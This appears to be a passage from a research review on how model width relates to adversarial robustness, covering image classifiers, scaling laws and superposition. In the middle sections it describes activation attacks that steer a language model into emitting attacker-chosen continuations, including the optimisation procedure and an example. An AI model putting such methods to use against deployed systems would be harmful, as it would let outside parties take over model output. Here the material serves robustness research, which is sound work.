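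The drop in robust accuracy between factors 5 and 10 under TRADES is also weak evidence. At 0.27 points, it is smaller than the reported spread of 0.39 points at factor 10. Wu and colleagues also ran three other attacks on these networks, and the wider one was more accurate under all three. Under FAB, the strongest of the four attacks, accuracy was 52.13% at factor 5 and 52.68% at factor 10.

### The best penalty changes with width

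Wu and colleagues then trained each network with six values of λ. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD, with the best value for each width in bold.

| λ | Width factor 1 | Width factor 5 | Width factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.81% | 54.45% | 54.18% |
| 9 | **48.01%** | 55.34% | 55.29% |
| 12 | 47.87% | **55.61%** | 55.98% |
| 15 | 47.15% | 55.49% | 55.96% |
| 18 | 47.02% | 55.43% | **56.43%** |
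| 21 | 46.26% | 55.31% | 56.07% |

Tuning λ at width factor 1 and copying it to factor 10 would give 55.29%, which is 1.14 points below the best result. Copying λ = 6 from the original TRADES work would give a result 2.25 points below the best.

Copying λ can also lead to a wrong conclusion about width. With λ = 9, doubling the width factor from 5 to 10 appears to bring no gain. When each network uses its own best λ, the same doubling adds 0.82 points. Going from factor 1 to factor 5 adds at least 6.6 points for every λ in the table, so that gain does not depend on careful tuning.

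Wu and colleagues found a similar shift with Mądry's method, where the best values were 1.25, 1.75 and 2.00. They tried nothing larger than 2.00, so the optimum at factor 10 may be higher. On CIFAR-100, λ = 18 was again the best of three values at factor 10, and it was also the largest. In DenseNet, a different architecture, the best of the same three values rose from 6 in a narrow network to 12 in a wide one, although the differences were under half a point.

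With TRADES, stability at the best λ was almost the same for each width (71.92%, 72.00% and 72.04%). This suggests that a wide network can be tuned simply by raising λ until its stability matches that of the tuned narrow one. The same approach would have failed with Mądry's method, where stability at the best λ fell from 70.34% to 67.31% and then to 65.71%.

### Width Adjusted Regularization

Wu and colleagues propose transferring a ratio between the two parts of the loss instead of λ itself. They assume that the best ratio of natural loss to penalty is roughly the same at every width. Their method, Width Adjusted Regularization (WAR), works as follows:

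1. Tune λ on a thin network. With a width factor of 0.5, the best λ was 6, and the search took 18 GPU hours.
2. At the end of that training, record the natural loss divided by the penalty. This target ratio, written ζ, was 30.
3. Start training the wide network with λ = 0.
4. For each batch, attack the images and compute the natural loss and the penalty.
5. Add 0.1 × (ζ − current ratio) to λ. If this makes λ negative, set it to zero.
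6. Update the weights using the new λ, then repeat from step 4 with the next batch.

If the natural loss on a batch is 0.50 and the penalty is 0.02, their ratio is 25. This is below the target of 30, so the penalty is too large. λ rises by 0.5, and training puts more weight on stability. If the penalty were 0.0125, the ratio would be 40 and λ would fall by 1.

The next table compares WAR with copying λ = 6 and with trying all six values by hand. The GPU hours for WAR and for copying include the 18 hours spent on the thin network.

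| Width factor | Copied λ: robust accuracy, GPU hours | Manual search: λ, robust accuracy, GPU hours | WAR: final λ, robust accuracy, GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.81%, 30 | 9, 48.01%, 72 | 9.12, 48.06%, 30 |
| 5 | 54.45%, 38 | 12, 55.61%, 120 | 14.37, 55.62%, 38 |
| 10 | 54.18%, 50 | 18, 56.43%, 192 | 16.43, 56.46%, 50 |

At factor 10, WAR matched the accuracy of the manual search in about a quarter of the time. The 0.03-point difference is three images out of 10,000, so neither method is more accurate. WAR would save less time against a less thorough search. Training the wide network with only λ = 12 and λ = 18 would have taken 64 hours and found the same best value. A single run with λ = 12 would have reached 55.98%.

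WAR also improved on ordinary TRADES under AutoAttack, which makes gradient masking a less likely explanation for the gain. A WAR network with width factor 10 scored 54.73%, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network.

### How well the data determine the best penalty

The best λ at factor 5 is poorly determined. Between λ = 9 and λ = 21, robust accuracy varied by only 0.30 points, or 30 test images. At factor 10, robust accuracy was almost equal at λ = 12 and λ = 15, rose at 18 and fell again at 21. The results show fairly clearly that λ = 6 is too low for the two wider networks, but they don't establish that the best λ follows the sequence 9, 12, 18.

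This matters for predicting λ for a still wider network. In the manual search, the best λ grew by a third when the width factor rose fivefold, then by half when it only doubled, so the growth seems to speed up. It seems to slow down in the WAR runs, where λ grew by 58% and then by 14%. If λ grew by the same percentage at the next doubling as at the last one, the manual search would predict 27 for width factor 20, and WAR about 19. Three widths are too few to show which prediction is better.

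Another problem is that all the networks started at a learning rate of 0.1, although Yang and colleagues had found that the best rate under standard parametrization can shift a great deal with width. WideResNets use batch normalization, which may reduce the shift, but part of the change in the best λ may still come from training the widest network at an unsuitable rate. Tuning the learning rate separately for each width and λ would test this.

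The best penalty λ at a fixed width also depends on the training method. When Wu and colleagues added adversarial weight perturbation, which attacks the weights as well as the images during training, a network with width factor 10 did best at λ = 12. It reached 59.34%, compared with 59.01% at λ = 6 and 58.72% at λ = 18. In general, it is better to retune λ after a large change in width than to treat 18 as a standard value for wide networks.

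### Later evidence on width and depth

Later results give some support to the finding that doubling the width of an already wide network modestly improves robustness. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers maintained by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists three training methods with WideResNet-34 results at width factors of 10 and 20. From factor 10 to factor 20, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 52.86% to 53.57% with Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training, from 56.94% to 57.71% with Low Temperature Distillation, and from 57.30% to 58.09% with a method that filters training data. These gains of 0.7 to 0.8 points are close to the 0.82 points that Wu and colleagues found between factors 5 and 10. However, the *RobustBench* comparisons were not controlled width sweeps, so other settings may have changed along with width.

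*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes experiments that varied the depth and width of WideResNets on CIFAR-10. Larger networks were more robust, and at equal parameter counts, deeper networks could be more robust than wider ones.

*RobArch* (2023) reports a similar result for variants of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. Increasing the number of blocks from 16 to 27 and making them narrower raised robust accuracy by 2.0 to 2.8 points, depending on the budget. Adding more blocks and narrowing them further made training unstable, and the networks began to show catastrophic overfitting, in which the training loss suddenly drops and robustness collapses.

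*Robust Principles* (2023) gives a guideline based on the average ratio of a stage's width to its depth. This ratio was between 7.5 and 13.5 in the most robust networks, compared with 32 in ResNet-50. These results are compatible with a benefit from width at fixed depth, because at a fixed parameter count a wider network must have fewer layers.

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) presents a more direct challenge, covering 343 depth settings and 512 width settings on CIFAR-10. Neither total depth nor total width correlated substantially with robust accuracy. Networks that required the same amount of computation differed widely in robust accuracy, depending on how layers and channels were divided among the three stages.

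One reason may be that width has opposite effects in different parts of the network. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021), narrowing either of the first two stages harmed robustness. Narrowing the last stage could improve it, but narrowing that stage too far, by cutting its width factor from 4 to 2, reduced robustness. Wu and colleagues widened all three stages in proportion, so their trend combines these effects and may not apply to a wide network that divides its channels differently from the narrow one.

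### A scaling law for compute

Researchers fit scaling laws to predict robust accuracy from total model size, training data or compute. These laws cover a much larger range than the width studies, but they usually treat width and depth as interchangeable.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10. The networks had between 36 million and 266 million parameters. Training runs also differed in the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps, the number of epochs and whether they included a million synthetic images. The researchers measured compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), divided its range into 19 bins and took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each bin. They then fitted

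accuracy ∝ FLOPs^0.01

with an R² of 0.76. At this rate, ten times as much compute raises an accuracy of 60% to only 61.4%.

The formula is a poor basis for longer forecasts because the exponent is so small that slight errors in it change the result enormously. With an exponent of exactly 0.01, going from 60% to 70% takes about 5 million times as much compute. But 0.01 could be rounded from anything between 0.005 and 0.015, which would put the increase anywhere from 24 trillion times to 29,000 times.

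Other training recipes had already passed 70% by then, so the formula does not describe a general limit. The best network among the 320 reached 60.14%. Debenedetti and colleagues also tried to reproduce a published WideResNet-70-16 result of 63.58% and got 59.92%. They checked the code and settings carefully but could not find the cause. The 3.7-point gap is larger than most of the differences between widths in this section, so comparing networks from different research groups is risky even when their recipes look the same.

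With synthetic data, model size affected robust accuracy more and the choice of loss affected it less. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one small dataset and had no confidence intervals.

### Model size, data and data quality

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of model size and data. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The networks saw almost every image only once. The images came from seven generator settings with FID scores from 1.65 to 35.54. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower score means better images.

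Their main formula predicts the TRADES loss on test images under attack. For a hypothetical generator with an FID of zero, it is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. For other generators, the formula multiplies the constant 0.48 by (1 + FID)^0.16 and the coefficient 9.89 by (1 + FID)^(−0.28). It predicted the losses for two generators that the researchers had left out of the fit.

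The formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of widening. WideResNet-82-8 has 79 million parameters, and doubling its width factor to 16 gives 316 million, which lowers the first term from 0.085 to 0.061. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line that converts loss to accuracy, and it predicts a gain of about 1.8 points of robust accuracy from this change. Doubling the width again would add about 1.3 points.

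Each doubling of width also quadruples the training compute. Using that compute to train the 79-million-parameter network on 400 million images of the best quality instead of 100 million would add about 2.2 points, so widening would be the worse choice at that size.

Training compute was about 7,822 × N × D FLOPs, whereas the usual estimate for language models is 6 × N × D. The factor is so large partly because a convolutional network reuses each weight at many positions in the image. Adversarial training contributes another factor of nine, because an ordinary training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes, while a step with ten attack iterations and the TRADES loss takes about as much as 27.

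Under the fitted law, the loss for a given amount of compute is lowest when N grows as compute^0.48 and D grows as compute^0.52. With 100 times as much compute, the best network is about 9 times as large and trains on about 11 times as many images.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested this advice using the same amount of compute as an earlier record holder, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. The law predicted that a smaller network trained on more data would do better. Their WideResNet-82-8, with half the width factor and 79 million parameters, reached 71.59%. So a wider network can be less robust for the same total compute, even if it is more robust after the same number of training images.

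They then trained a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters on 500 million samples and reached 73.71%, a new record. These successes show that the law is useful somewhat beyond the range of the original data. It has two weaknesses as a law of width: it uses only the parameter count, although the studies above suggest that width and depth have different effects, and it was fitted with the penalty strength λ set to 5 in every network, while width factors ranged from 4 to 16. If the best λ rises with width in this setting too, the law underestimates what well-tuned wide networks could achieve.

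### The forecast of a ceiling

As N and D grow without limit, only the constant in the formula remains. For perfect synthetic data, the constant is 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy ceiling of about 90%. For the best generator in the study, it is about 0.56, which lowers the ceiling to about 84%.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy will approach this ceiling slowly. When compute is divided optimally between model size and data, each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 24% of the loss above the floor. They estimate that human-level performance, also around 90%, would require roughly 10^30 FLOPs, about 700 million times the compute used for their record network. 25,000 high-end GPUs would need about 3,000 years to do that much computation.

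The exact number of years deserves little confidence. The largest run behind the main fit used about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOPs, so the forecast extends the curve by a factor of about 4 billion. The choice of formula already matters at 10^25 FLOPs, where Bartoldson and colleagues compared the predictions of three fits for one of the better generators. A power law without a floor gives a loss of 0.50, the main formula gives 0.61 and a third formula gives 0.63. They convert these losses to accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. The forecast is more credible as evidence that scaling up current methods brings slow progress.

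The human accuracy figure comes from a small study in which three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the record network had misclassified. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had removed the original object or made it look like something else. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

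Part of the apparent ceiling may therefore come from the test, because no classifier should give the original label to an image that now shows something else. Excluding these invalid images raises the record network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The exact human level remains uncertain because the estimate comes from only three participants, and the attacks targeted the network rather than people.

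### Where CIFAR-10 robustness stands

As of April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the 2024 WideResNet-94-16 first for max-norm attacks of 8/255, with a score of 73.71%. A modification called MeanSparse, which removes small variations in the network's internal features, had raised the same network's score under AutoAttack to 75.28%. A stronger attack designed to get around the modification then lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network.

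Two years without a higher leaderboard score are consistent with the forecast of slow progress but are not enough to test it. The leaderboard includes only models that researchers submit, and a proper test would need training runs far larger than the record network's 1.4 × 10^21 FLOPs.

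## Embedding dimension and control over a language model's output

An attacker who can change a language model's token vectors has more numbers to change when the model is wider, whereas widening an image classifier doesn't add pixels to the image. This could make wider language models easier to control. But networks also seem to store more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. More dimensions would let those features overlap less, which could make wider models harder to attack.

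### Forcing a random continuation

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) proposed that the amount of text an attacker can dictate is proportional to the number of activation values the attacker controls. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025) reported measurements on eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Some real systems could give an attacker control of activation values. Models that accept images often insert them as vectors between the token vectors, and some retrieval systems insert encoded documents the same way.

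Each run of the experiment has four steps:

1. Draw a random context and a random target of t tokens.
2. Add a perturbation to the vectors of the first a context tokens, just after the embedding layer.
3. Adjust the perturbation with 300 steps of Adam, at a learning rate of 0.1, to make the target more likely as the continuation.
4. Record the share of target tokens that the model ranks first at their positions.

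Fort repeated this for targets ranging from one token to more than a thousand and fitted an S-shaped curve to the shares. The curve gives t_max, the target length at which the share falls to 50%. Random targets make the test demanding because the model would almost never produce them without the attack.

At t_max, the attack gets half of the target's tokens right, which is weaker than forcing the whole target in half of the runs. Fort's procedure also supplies the correct earlier target tokens at each position. If the model were instead generating from its own output, one wrong token would change the input for everything after it. So t_max overstates the length that an attacker could dictate word for word. Exact control does work over shorter lengths, and in one example, changing all 1,024 entries of a single token's vector made a model output a 40-token poem.

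The main tests used Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. In Pythia-1.4B, whose token vectors have 2,048 entries, t_max was 124 with one attacked token, 262 with two, 511 with four and 910 with eight. These values lie close to the straight line t_max = κa, where a is the number of attacked tokens. The slope κ, which Fort calls the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens that one token's worth of activations can control.

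Fort also weakened the attack in two ways. Some runs required one perturbation to work for n different pairs of context and target at once. Others let the attacker change only a random fraction f of the entries in each vector. With both restrictions included, the law is t_max = κfa/n, and the results for twelve combinations of a, f and n in Pythia-1.4B all fell near it.

The attacked tokens do not have to be next to the target. In the smallest Pythia model, κ stayed at about 24 with up to 100 unaltered tokens in between, then fell slowly to about 8 at 2,000 tokens.

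### The bit-counting argument

Fort explains κ by counting bits. A token vector has d_model entries of p bits each, so an attacker who controls one vector controls d_model · p bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂ V bits, so dictating κ tokens takes κ · log₂ V bits. If each output bit requires χ input bits, then

κ = d_model · p / (χ · log₂ V)

Fort calls the ratio of bits in the attacked vectors to bits of output they control the attack resistance, χ. In Pythia-70M, an attacked vector has 512 dimensions of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. It controls 24.2 tokens of 15.6 bits each, or 378 bits, so χ is 21.7. Only half of the tokens at t_max are correct, so counting only those would roughly double χ in every model without changing how the models compare.

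With B bits, an attacker can choose between at most 2^B outputs, so χ must be at least 1 if every target is reachable. This counting argument does not require χ to be the same in every model. Fort assumes that it is and checks the assumption against the measurements. If the assumption holds, κ grows in proportion to d_model.

The check tests only the dependence on d_model. All eight models have 16-bit activations and vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, so χ is d_model/κ multiplied by about 1.02. The results therefore can't show whether halving p would halve κ, and Fort suspects that the models do not use all 16 bits. Replacing whole tokens in the smallest Pythia model gives a χ of about 8, compared with 22 for activations. Fort considers these values close, given how different the two attacks are.

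### How constant the resistance is

| Model | Parameters | d_model | κ | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
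| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

Fort describes χ as remarkably stable. This is roughly true within Pythia, where χ stays between 15 and 25 and κ grows 4.3-fold as d_model grows fivefold. But κ grows unevenly, nearly doubling from 768 to 1,024 dimensions and falling by 18% from 2,048 to 2,560. The reported uncertainty in χ is only about 0.5 for the three largest Pythia models, so the differences between them are too large to be noise in the fits. An extrapolation from these five points would depend heavily on which points were included.

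χ varies more across model families. Three of the models have an embedding dimension of 2,048, but their κ ranges from 42.8 to 128.4. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 share an architecture and differ mainly in their training data, yet κ is 83% higher in Phi-1.5. Training data can therefore matter as much as doubling the embedding dimension.

Some of the κ values are uncertain. For Pythia-1.4B, Fort also reports a κ of about 119 from the runs that varied only a and n, which gives a χ of 17.6 instead of 16.3. For Pythia-160M, one plot shows a κ of 31.2 instead of 36.2, which would raise χ from 21.7 to about 25.

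The drop in κ at the largest Pythia model depends on how strong the attack is. With eight attacked tokens, t_max was 835 in the 2.8B model and 910 in the 1.4B model. With one attacked token, the two were almost equal, at 123.7 and 124.2. When one perturbation had to work for eight targets at once, t_max was higher in the larger model, at 22.9 against 16.8. So the larger model's t_max is noticeably lower only when the targets are long. It may need more than 300 steps to fit them, in which case the measured κ is an underestimate.

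The Pythia models also get deeper as they get wider, from 6 layers at 512 dimensions to 32 at 2,560, so they don't isolate the effect of width. Fort concludes that κ depends on d_model rather than on parameter count, but d_model and parameter count rise together, and κ also grows roughly as the 0.4 power of parameter count. The cleanest comparison is between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, which both have 24 layers. κ rises by a factor of 1.83 as d_model doubles, although the two models were not trained on identical data.

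The runs in which the attacker controls only a fraction f of the entries give better evidence, because they vary the number of entries the attacker can change without changing the model. According to the fitted law, an attacker can dictate about 64 tokens by controlling 1,024 of the 2,048 entries in Pythia-1.4B, and about 70 by controlling all 1,024 entries in Pythia-410M. With 512 entries, the attacker can dictate about 32 tokens in Pythia-1.4B and 24 in Pythia-70M. The number of tokens an attacker can dictate therefore depends much more on how many entries the attacker can change than on the model's width.

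### Control without a limit on size

Fort's procedure puts no limit on the size of the perturbation. It has no budget ε, no projection onto an allowed set and no penalty on the perturbation's norm. Adam moves each entry by roughly the learning rate at each step, so an entry could move by about 30 over a whole run.

In one published example, an attack made a model continue "1 + 2 =" with "turtle" by changing 25 of the 1,024 entries in the first token's vector. The largest change was 8.2, and the perturbation had a Euclidean length of about 17.7. Fort does not give the length of the original vector, so the perturbation's relative size is unknown. This matters because a perturbation much longer than the original vector would in effect replace it.

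κ measures how much text an attacker can get out of a fixed model by choosing d_model numbers freely, not how sensitive the model is to small perturbations. Two models with κ values of 24 and 128 could both need a perturbation of 5% of the vector's length to change the next token. The growth of κ with d_model therefore doesn't show that wider models are more sensitive to small perturbations.

A researcher could connect the two questions by repeating the experiment with perturbations limited to, say, 1%, 10% and 100% of the original vector's length, and measuring t_max for every model at each limit. If κ/d_model were constant across models at all three limits, Fort's law would hold for small perturbations too. If it were constant only at the largest limit, the law would apply only to attacks that overwrite the original vector.

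### Features that share dimensions

Superposition gives a different reason for dimension to matter. In this research, a feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French, that a network represents as a direction in its activation space. The hidden vector is a sum of these directions, h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and each vᵢ has length 1. To read feature j, a later layer takes the dot product of h with vⱼ, which gives

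aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all i other than j

The sum is interference from the other features. It is always zero only if vⱼ is perpendicular to every other feature's direction, and an n-dimensional space can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions. If there are more than n features, some must overlap. The interference is usually small when few features are active, but an attacker can make it large by activating many overlapping features at once.

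Overlap can also bring decision boundaries closer to h. Suppose a network represents each class by a direction of length 1 and picks the class whose direction best matches h. With four classes spread evenly around a circle, an h equal to one of the class directions is 0.71 from the nearest boundary. With eight classes on the same circle, the distance is 0.38. Giving the eight classes eight dimensions, so that all their directions are at right angles, restores it to 0.71. In this example, more dimensions for the same number of classes make the network more robust, even though the attacker can move h in more directions.

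### Toy models

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial attacks. Their network compresses a list of feature values into a smaller hidden layer and tries to reconstruct the list with a ReLU output. When features are rarely active, the network stores more of them than it has hidden units, which is called superposition. The stored features interfere slightly with one another, and negative biases in the output layer suppress this interference. An attacker can raise many interfering features slightly so that their combined effect exceeds the bias. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, under attacks at most a tenth the length of the average input vector.

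Vulnerability in these models closely followed the number of features per dimension. A simplified calculation that leaves out the ReLU and the bias suggests why. An attacker who changes the feature values by a Euclidean length ε can shift the readout of feature j by at most ε times the square root of Σ(vᵢ·vⱼ)², where the sum now includes feature j. If M features are spread evenly over n dimensions, with M at least n, this sum equals M/n, so the largest shift is ε√(M/n). For 100 features, that is 2.24ε in 20 dimensions, 1.58ε in 40 and ε in 100.

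Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used this kind of model to test cause and effect in both directions. They trained 30 networks, each with 100 features and 20 hidden units, on data in which each feature was active between 10% and 100% of the time. Networks trained on rarer features stored more features per dimension and were more vulnerable to a gradient attack. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

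When the network stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, vulnerability to the gradient attack went against the trend and dropped for a while before rising again.

Gorton and Lewis then trained the same kind of network on an equal mix of clean and attacked examples. At a given sparsity, adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In the networks they compared in detail, it roughly halved the average overlap between features. The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of the same number of features are harder to attack than others.

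These experiments vary superposition by changing how often features are active in the data, and every network has 20 hidden units. They support the idea that the number of features per dimension matters, but they do not test the effect of width. Changing the data also changes the inputs on which the attack is measured. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the trend rather than create it, because rarer features leave fewer ReLU units active for a gradient attack to use.

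### Varying features and width separately

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues come closer to a width experiment in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026). In their synthetic task, each input holds several pieces of evidence for each of k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network passes the input through a linear layer of m dimensions, then computes one score per class. Because the rule is exact, they can check whether an attack fooled the network or changed the correct answer.

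When m equalled k, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The table shows robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.2 as the number of classes per dimension rises.

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions | 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% (2 classes) | 92.0% (5 classes) |
| 2 | 75.8% (4 classes) | 87.2% (10 classes) |
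| 3 | 31.0% (6 classes) | 59.0% (15 classes) |
| 4 | 11.1% (8 classes) | 33.5% (20 classes) |

Robust accuracy falls steeply down both columns. Stevinson and colleagues also say that more dimensions improve robustness at the same number of classes per dimension. The last three rows support this, but in the first row robust accuracy is lower with five dimensions.

The table also allows a rough comparison at a nearly fixed number of classes. Eight classes in two dimensions give 11.1%, while ten classes in five dimensions give 87.2%. As the superposition account predicts, the wider network is far more robust, even though it has two more classes to tell apart.

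However, the experiment varies more than overlap. Each added class brings its own inputs, so going down a column also gives the attacker more coordinates to change, which could explain part of the fall in robust accuracy. Gorton and Lewis avoid this problem by keeping the number of features fixed at 100.

Stevinson and colleagues derive the best attack for this network. To switch the output from class A to class B, the attacker changes each input according to how well its direction in the hidden layer matches the difference between the readout directions of B and A. Attacks found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 is a perfect match. But in a linear network, the predicted attack is the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores, so PGD should find it with or without superposition. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that the formula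 alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

When the data did not determine how features were arranged, networks trained from different random starts arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred. These comparisons were all between networks of equal width. A wider network would usually have smaller overlaps between features, so attacks built on a narrow network may transfer to it less well.

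### Trained image classifiers

Nobody knows the full list of features in a trained network. Stevinson and colleagues partly avoid this problem by treating the classes as features, since their readout directions are the rows of the final weight matrix. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the ten class scores. They measured how well the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's effects on the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 with 2 dimensions and fell to 0.16 with 10.

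Robustness barely changed, however. The last column can be calculated from the two accuracies.

| Dimensions before the class scores | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack (2/255) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 80% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 84% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 85% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 85% |

Stevinson and colleagues use these results to argue that vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images improved along with clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack stayed low. Widening this layer reduced the average overlap between classes from about 0.61 to 0.12, but attacks succeeded at least as often. Overlap in the last layer predicted what the attacks looked like but not how often they worked. The networks may have had weaknesses in earlier layers, which the extra dimensions did not affect.

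A layer's activations can also occupy far fewer dimensions than its nominal width. Stevinson and colleagues trained similar transformers without the narrow layer and varied the weight decay. The embedding dimension was 384 in all of them, but 95% of the variation in the activations lay within 29 dimensions with the weakest weight decay and 6 with the strongest. As the number of occupied dimensions fell, the correlation between overlaps and attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Researchers who vary width should therefore record how many dimensions the activations occupy, since a model with twice the width may not use twice as many.

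Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to look for superposition inside ResNet18, an image classifier. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct each activation vector from a few directions in a large learned list. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained classifiers more accurately than those of ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because fewer overlapping features should be easier to separate. They also found that PGD attacks raised the number of active directions in the last stage from 126 to 351, which is consistent with the attacks pushing many features at once.

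Both findings depend on the autoencoder. Its error could fall for reasons other than less superposition, and Shi and colleagues note that the possible confounds remain untested. They also describe a study by Bereska and colleagues (2025) that estimated the number of features from how evenly activity is spread over the autoencoder's directions. In that study, adversarial training tended to increase the number of features on simple tasks in networks with spare capacity, and to reduce it on hard tasks or in small networks.

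The evidence shows that superposition can cause vulnerability in small networks that have too few dimensions for their features. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. Shi and colleagues conclude that its importance in ordinary deep networks is unresolved.

### Separating room from overlap

Fort's law and the superposition account can both be right, because they concern different quantities. Fort's law describes how much text an attacker can dictate with changes of any size. The superposition calculation describes how far a small change to the input can shift one readout. This is what each predicts when the embedding dimension doubles, as long as features still outnumber dimensions:

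| Number of stored features | Tokens the attacker can dictate (κ) | Largest shift from a small input change, √(M/n) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Doubles | Falls by 29% |
| Doubles | Doubles | Stays the same |
| Quadruples | Doubles | Rises by 41% |

It is unclear which row describes real language models. Stevinson and colleagues expect larger models to have more features, partly because text contains many rare but useful concepts and partly because larger models need autoencoders with longer lists of directions. But researchers choose the length of that list. Shi and colleagues cite a warning from the team that built one large collection of autoencoders that learning 30 million directions would not establish that there are 30 million features.

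The output layer is an exception because it needs one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The Pythia models have about 98 tokens per dimension at 512 dimensions and 20 at 2,560. Overlap between token directions probably falls as these models widen, though earlier layers may behave differently. Researchers could measure this overlap from the weights.

A controlled experiment would train networks with different hidden dimensions, n, on synthetic data with a known number of features, M. The attacker could change the hidden vector only within a random subspace of r dimensions. In this setup, the two explanations predict different results for small attacks.

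| Change | If the attacker's room matters | If overlap matters |
|---|---|---|
| Double n, keep M and r | No change | Less vulnerable |
| Double M, keep n and r | No change | More vulnerable |
| Double r, keep the network | More vulnerable | No prediction |

A small attack in a random subspace is weaker by a factor of about √(r/n) even if overlap doesn't change, so the researcher should multiply the attack budget by √(n/r) to compensate. The researcher should also count the features each network learned, because a narrow network may ignore rare features instead of storing them. In a toy model, the researcher can read this count directly from the weights.

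With existing language models, a researcher could compare an attack on 512 random entries of Pythia-1.4B's token vectors with an attack on all 512 entries in Pythia-70M. The attacker could then change the same number of entries per token vector, and only the model would differ. For perturbations of unlimited size, Fort's law already gives 32 controlled tokens for Pythia-1.4B and 24 for Pythia-70M, so the wider model was slightly easier to control. Repeating the comparison with a small relative budget, corrected for the random subspace, would show whether that also holds for small perturbations. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B would be a better pair because they have the same depth.

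## Comparing language models of different sizes under attack

Many attackers can reach a language model only through its text input. Text attacks also avoid a complication of attacks on activations, which have more dimensions to perturb in wider models. Finding models to compare is the harder problem, because few groups can afford to train a series of large transformers that differ only in width. Researchers therefore usually attack published model families, whose members differ in depth and often in training as well as width. Comparing these models shows the effect of overall size but doesn't isolate the effect of width.

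### What changes within a model family

Howe and colleagues attacked classifiers built from Pythia and Qwen2.5, a newer family from Alibaba. The table shows the ten sizes of Pythia. The classifiers have fewer parameters than the original models because Howe and colleagues replaced the matrix that produces token scores with a small layer that produces class scores.

| Pythia model | Parameters as a classifier | Layers | d_model |
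|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 7.6 million | 6 | 128 |
| 31M | 17.6 million | 6 | 256 |
| 70M | 45 million | 6 | 512 |
| 160M | 124 million | 12 | 768 |
| 410M | 354 million | 24 | 1,024 |
| 1B | 909 million | 16 | 2,048 |
| 1.4B | 1.3 billion | 24 | 2,048 |
| 2.8B | 2.6 billion | 32 | 2,560 |
| 6.9B | 6.7 billion | 32 | 4,096 |
| 12B | 11.6 billion | 36 | 5,120 |

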